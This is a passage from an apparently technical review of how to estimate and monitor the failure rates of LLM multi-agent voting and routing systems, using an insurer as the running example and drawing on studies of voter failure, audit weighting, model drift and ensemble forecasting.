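| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 0.0016–0.1370 | 0.4234–0.4369 | 0.3390–0.3769 |
| Vote, calculated | | | 0.0010–0.0336 | 0.0443–0.0691 | 0.0357–0.0620 |
| Vote, measured | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | | | 0.0120–0.0499 |

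The researchers calculated the first interval for the vote from the three agents' separate results. They calculated the second by treating the vote as a single agent and counting its failures.

### A voter that can fail

The software that combines the answers can also go wrong, for instance by misreading an agent's output. Custers and Aslansefat (2026), in *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks*, had earlier passed confidence estimates through a network of agents doing actuarial work. According to Tunctürk and colleagues, such methods assume that the combination rule never fails. Their own formula drops this assumption:

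system failure rate = v + (1 − v) × F,

where v is the probability that the voter fails and F is the probability that at least two of the three agents fail. However many agents the developer adds, the system's failure rate cannot fall below v.

For substances with several statements, the upper ends of the intervals give failure probabilities of 0.0260 for GPT-5-mini, 0.1291 for Gemini and 0.4369 for Qwen. If the agents fail independently, the probability F that at least two of them fail is 0.068, and with v = 0.001 the system fails on 6.9% of these substances. Most of these failures come from Gemini and Qwen, which fail together with probability 0.1291 × 0.4369 = 0.056 and can then outvote GPT-5-mini.

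The calculated interval for the vote therefore lies almost entirely above GPT-5-mini's. Voting would protect a developer who might otherwise pick Qwen, but it has no clear advantage over GPT-5-mini alone. Tunctürk and colleagues recommend comparing a vote with the best single agent rather than the average one. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) supports this with forecasts about new ventures, where ensembles of the top three models and of all 20 both did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. In both cases, though, the researchers identified the best model from the same results they used for the comparison.

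With a perfect voter, the vote's calculated failure rate is 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points lower than Gemini-2.5-Flash's, depending on which ends of the intervals one compares. If the voter fails on 5% of inputs, the vote's interval rises to 0.0830–0.1080, and its advantage over Gemini shrinks to between −0.1 and 1.8 points. If the voter fails on 10%, the vote has a higher failure rate than Gemini at both ends of the intervals. These voter failure rates are assumed, because nobody has measured how often such voters fail.

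The actual vote failed once, after a server error removed Gemini's reply. The voting rules then required the two remaining models to agree, so the vote lost a code that one of them had left out. The other two votes with a missing reply were correct, as were all 87 votes with three replies. The formula does not cover votes with a missing reply, so it left out the only kind of failure that occurred here. An insurer that tests its vote should also test what happens when an agent doesn't answer.

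### Failures with a shared cause

To allow for shared errors, Tunctürk and colleagues assume that a fraction γ of the strongest agent's failures has a cause that makes all three agents fail at once. If the strongest agent fails on 2.6% of inputs and γ is 0.5, all three fail together from a shared cause on 1.3% of inputs, and their remaining failures are independent. Increasing γ from 0 to 1 raises the upper end of the vote's interval only from 0.0620 to 0.0723, because the strongest agent rarely fails.

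This leaves out errors that only the two weaker agents share, which could do more damage here. If Qwen failed every time Gemini did, the two would fail together on up to 12.9% of substances with several statements, rather than 5.6%. The small effect of γ is therefore weak evidence that shared errors don't matter.

In the test, Gemini and Qwen never failed on the same run, although about three shared failures would be expected if their errors were independent. This is probably why the measured failure rate was lower than the calculated one. But all of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three others. If those substances had been picked at random for each model from the seven possible ones, there would be no overlap with probability 4/7, so the result is weak evidence about whether the models' errors are related.

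### The same agents with a different mix

Suppose a company approves a system only if the upper end of its failure interval is below 0.05. The table shows the results of this test for the declared profile and for its reverse, in which 80% of substances have one statement.

| | 20% with one statement | 80% with one statement |
|---|---|---|
| Vote, calculated | 0.0357–0.0620 | 0.0097–0.0407 |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.0005–0.0361 | 0.0009–0.0663 |

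For the vote, the upper end is 0.2 × 0.0336 + 0.8 × 0.0691 = 0.0620 under the first profile and 0.8 × 0.0336 + 0.2 × 0.0691 = 0.0407 under the second. The company would approve GPT-5-mini and reject the vote under the first profile, and do the opposite under the second, although no agent has changed. The vote and GPT-5-mini have equal upper ends when about half the substances have one statement.

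The reversal depends on the priors, since no agent failed on a substance with one statement. GPT-5-mini's upper limit of 0.0764 for those substances is largely due to how little it was tested, and more tests could lower it enough to change the verdict again. Observed failure rates can also change a verdict. Gemini failed on 10.1% of runs with several statements and on no runs with one, so its overall failure rate is 8.1% under the first profile and 2.0% under the second.

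### How little nine substances can settle

The calculation treats every run as independent, but ten runs on acetone mostly show how well a model reads one page. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance once, GPT-5-mini's interval widened to 0.0038–0.3351 and the vote's to 0.0484–0.4066. These intervals overlap so much that the test cannot show whether the vote is better or worse than the best agent.

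The substances were also an ad hoc selection, and the 20:80 profile is not based on a usage log. A log could not supply the profile directly, because the number of hazard statements is what the system is trying to find. An operator would have to sort inputs by something known in advance, such as molecule size. The models may also have known some of the classifications from training without reading the page. All three models date from 2025, so the figures may not describe newer ones, and the researchers did not fix the exact versions of the two commercial models.

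### Checking answers at random

Reliability estimates made before deployment need to be updated during use. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026), a review of language models in autonomous systems, points out that operators learn outcomes only for the answers they use or check. The insurer would miss a decline in agent A if it stopped checking A because of its good record, or an improvement in agent B if it stopped using B because of its bad record. The review recommends that operators keep checking a random sample of answers and collecting evidence on every alternative.

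A sample that contains too many difficult cases needs a correction. Suppose the insurer's agents disagree on 100 of 1,000 claims, and an expert reviews those 100 and a random tenth of the 900 unanimous decisions. The expert finds that A was wrong on 30 of the 100 disputed claims and 3 of the 90 unanimous ones. Pooling the reviews gives A an error rate of 33/190, or 17%, which is far too high because disputed claims make up over half the sample but only a tenth of all claims.

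Inverse-probability weighting counts each reviewed claim as one divided by its probability of review. A disputed claim counts once and a unanimous one counts ten times, so the estimate is

(30 × 1 + 3 × 10) / 1,000 = 6%.

The correction also affects the agents' voting weights. If B was wrong on 50 of the disputed claims, its error rate is 28% without the correction and 8% with it, and the ratio of A's log-odds weight to B's falls from 1.64 to 1.13.

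The insurer has to record each claim's probability of review, and that probability must never be zero. Small probabilities also make the estimate noisy. Each error found among the unanimous claims adds one percentage point here, so finding two more by chance would raise A's estimated error rate from 6% to 8%. Some systems cap the largest weights to reduce this noise, but that brings back some of the bias. With a cap of 4, the estimate would be 42/460, or 9%.

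*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) explains that ordinary confidence intervals are generally invalid if the operator looks at results as they arrive and uses them to decide when to stop. An insurer that checks its figures every day and acts on the first bad one needs intervals designed for repeated checking, or it will raise too many false alarms.

### Sending some inputs to each agent at random

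When agents vote, each one answers every claim, so an expert review of one claim gives evidence about every agent. With a router, the insurer sees only the chosen agent's answer. In the earlier routing example, A is right on 90% of medical claims and 70% of luggage claims, but the insurer cannot measure the 70% because the router sends every luggage claim to B.

The insurer could send a random tenth of each kind of claim to the other agent. If 1,000 claims were split equally between medical and luggage, A would then make 45 errors on 450 medical claims and 15 errors on 50 luggage claims. Its raw error rate would be 60/500, or 12%. Dividing each error count by the probability that A received that kind of claim gives 45/0.9 + 15/0.1 = 200 errors per 1,000 claims, or 20%, which is A's true error rate on the full mix.

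With B's accuracies from the same example (70% and 80%), this random routing causes about 15 extra errors per 1,000 claims. Samani and Atkeson also suggest running a second model on the same inputs. The insurer could record the second answer without acting on it, which would use more computation but not reduce accuracy.

They add that each agent's answer should be recorded before any other component changes it. In one experiment, GPT-4's first plans were valid for 40 of 100 block-stacking problems. After a checking program sent invalid plans back for revision, 88 were valid. The second figure describes the whole loop, so it would be misleading as a measure of GPT-4 alone.

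### Fresh estimates after an update

When a provider updates a model, the old reliability record describes a different agent. Samani and Atkeson advise recording what changed and then estimating reliability again. Several things may have changed at once. For example, when one group moved a system of agents to a new 3D printer, the documentation that the agents received also changed.

A first check is to run the old and new versions on the same stored inputs. *RADE* (2026) measures drift as the share of requests whose outcome changes, such as from "pay" to "refer to a person", and recommends testing on both a fixed set and a fresh set of shifted inputs. If 15 of the insurer's 500 stored claims changed outcome, the drift would be 3%, and somebody could inspect those 15. The measure misses changes that leave the outcome the same, such as when a claim is still paid but in the wrong amount. *Test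 Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends running each test several times and setting separate limits for different types of risk, so that improvement on easy cases can't hide a new fault in dangerous ones.

Providers may also change a model without notice. Giving older labels less weight, as some methods for updating weights online do, helps the estimate follow such a change but bases it on fewer labels. A method tested in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) multiplies the weight of past labels by 0.95 with every new batch, so a label from 20 batches ago counts about a third as much as a new one.

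Even continuous monitoring can detect failures late. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) simulates a language model that begins at step 200 to receive questions it can't answer. Its error rate passes the permitted limit at step 280, but the alarm comes at about step 500, slightly earlier than a rival method's at step 530. An insurer with a similar monitor would act on many bad decisions before the alarm.

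### Evidence from systems in use

Field evidence on whether combination weights keep working is scarcer than any other kind. Samani and Atkeson describe studies of adaptive reliance on language models as limited. One of their examples, a router called ParetoBandit, gives older results less weight, but its developers tested it only on recorded results with artificial shifts.

Commercial routers provide practical experience but few measurements of reliability. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, and learns continuously from signals such as users' choices and measured correctness. Fortune (2025) reported that many people blamed this router for problems at GPT-5's launch. OpenAI later removed it for free users and those on the cheapest subscription, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why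 AI requires unlearning old habits*. The complaints and the removal don't show how often the router chose the wrong model or whether its choices got worse over time.

Pinterest has published better measurements, though only for single models, not for weights across agents. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed model that decides which doubtful posts need human review. Reviewers check the posts it flags and a sample of those it passes, and inverse-probability weighting turns these checks into an estimate of how many bad posts it misses. The new model passed 42% of posts without review, compared with 20% for its predecessor, and its estimated miss rate was slightly lower.

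Gao and colleagues also tested monthly retraining on six months of stored data, fixing the cut-off each month before testing on the next. When the model passed half the posts, it missed 17.7% of the bad ones after retraining on a representative random sample, and 13.3% after retraining on such a sample plus extra recent and borderline cases.

Another Pinterest system has used a language model to label posts every day for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain how to correct for the model's own errors:

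true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

If a model auditing the insurer's decisions detected 90% of errors and wrongly flagged 3% of correct decisions, then a flag rate of 8% would mean that 5.7% of decisions were actually wrong. The insurer would need regular human checks to know the 90% and 3% figures, since an auditor's reliability can drift too.

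The closest field evidence on changing weights comes from influenza forecasting. Each week, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) takes the equal-weight median of forecasts from about 30 teams. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the combined forecasts for three seasons, with weights based on each team's accuracy over the previous two, four or six weeks. The table gives the error of the national forecasts relative to the equal-weight median, so values below 1 are better.

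| Fitted rule | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Weighted median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Weighted median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Weighted mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Weighted mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Weighted mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In each of the three seasons, at least one fitted rule beat equal weights, but no single rule did so in all three. The two-week and four-week weighted means were the best rules in 2024–25, but all three weighted means were by far the worst in 2022–23. Fitted weights did better on state forecasts, with relative errors between 0.87 and 1.04. Frutos and colleagues suggest that equal weights may remain preferable until a fitted rule consistently does better.

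The length of the record may matter as well. In *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs*, a study of COVID-19 models, weights based on a few data points did no better than equal weights, while weights based on 31 weeks of data reduced the typical error by 23%. The influenza researchers could not build such a record across seasons because the teams' models changed from year to year. An insurer whose providers replace their models every few months would have the same problem.
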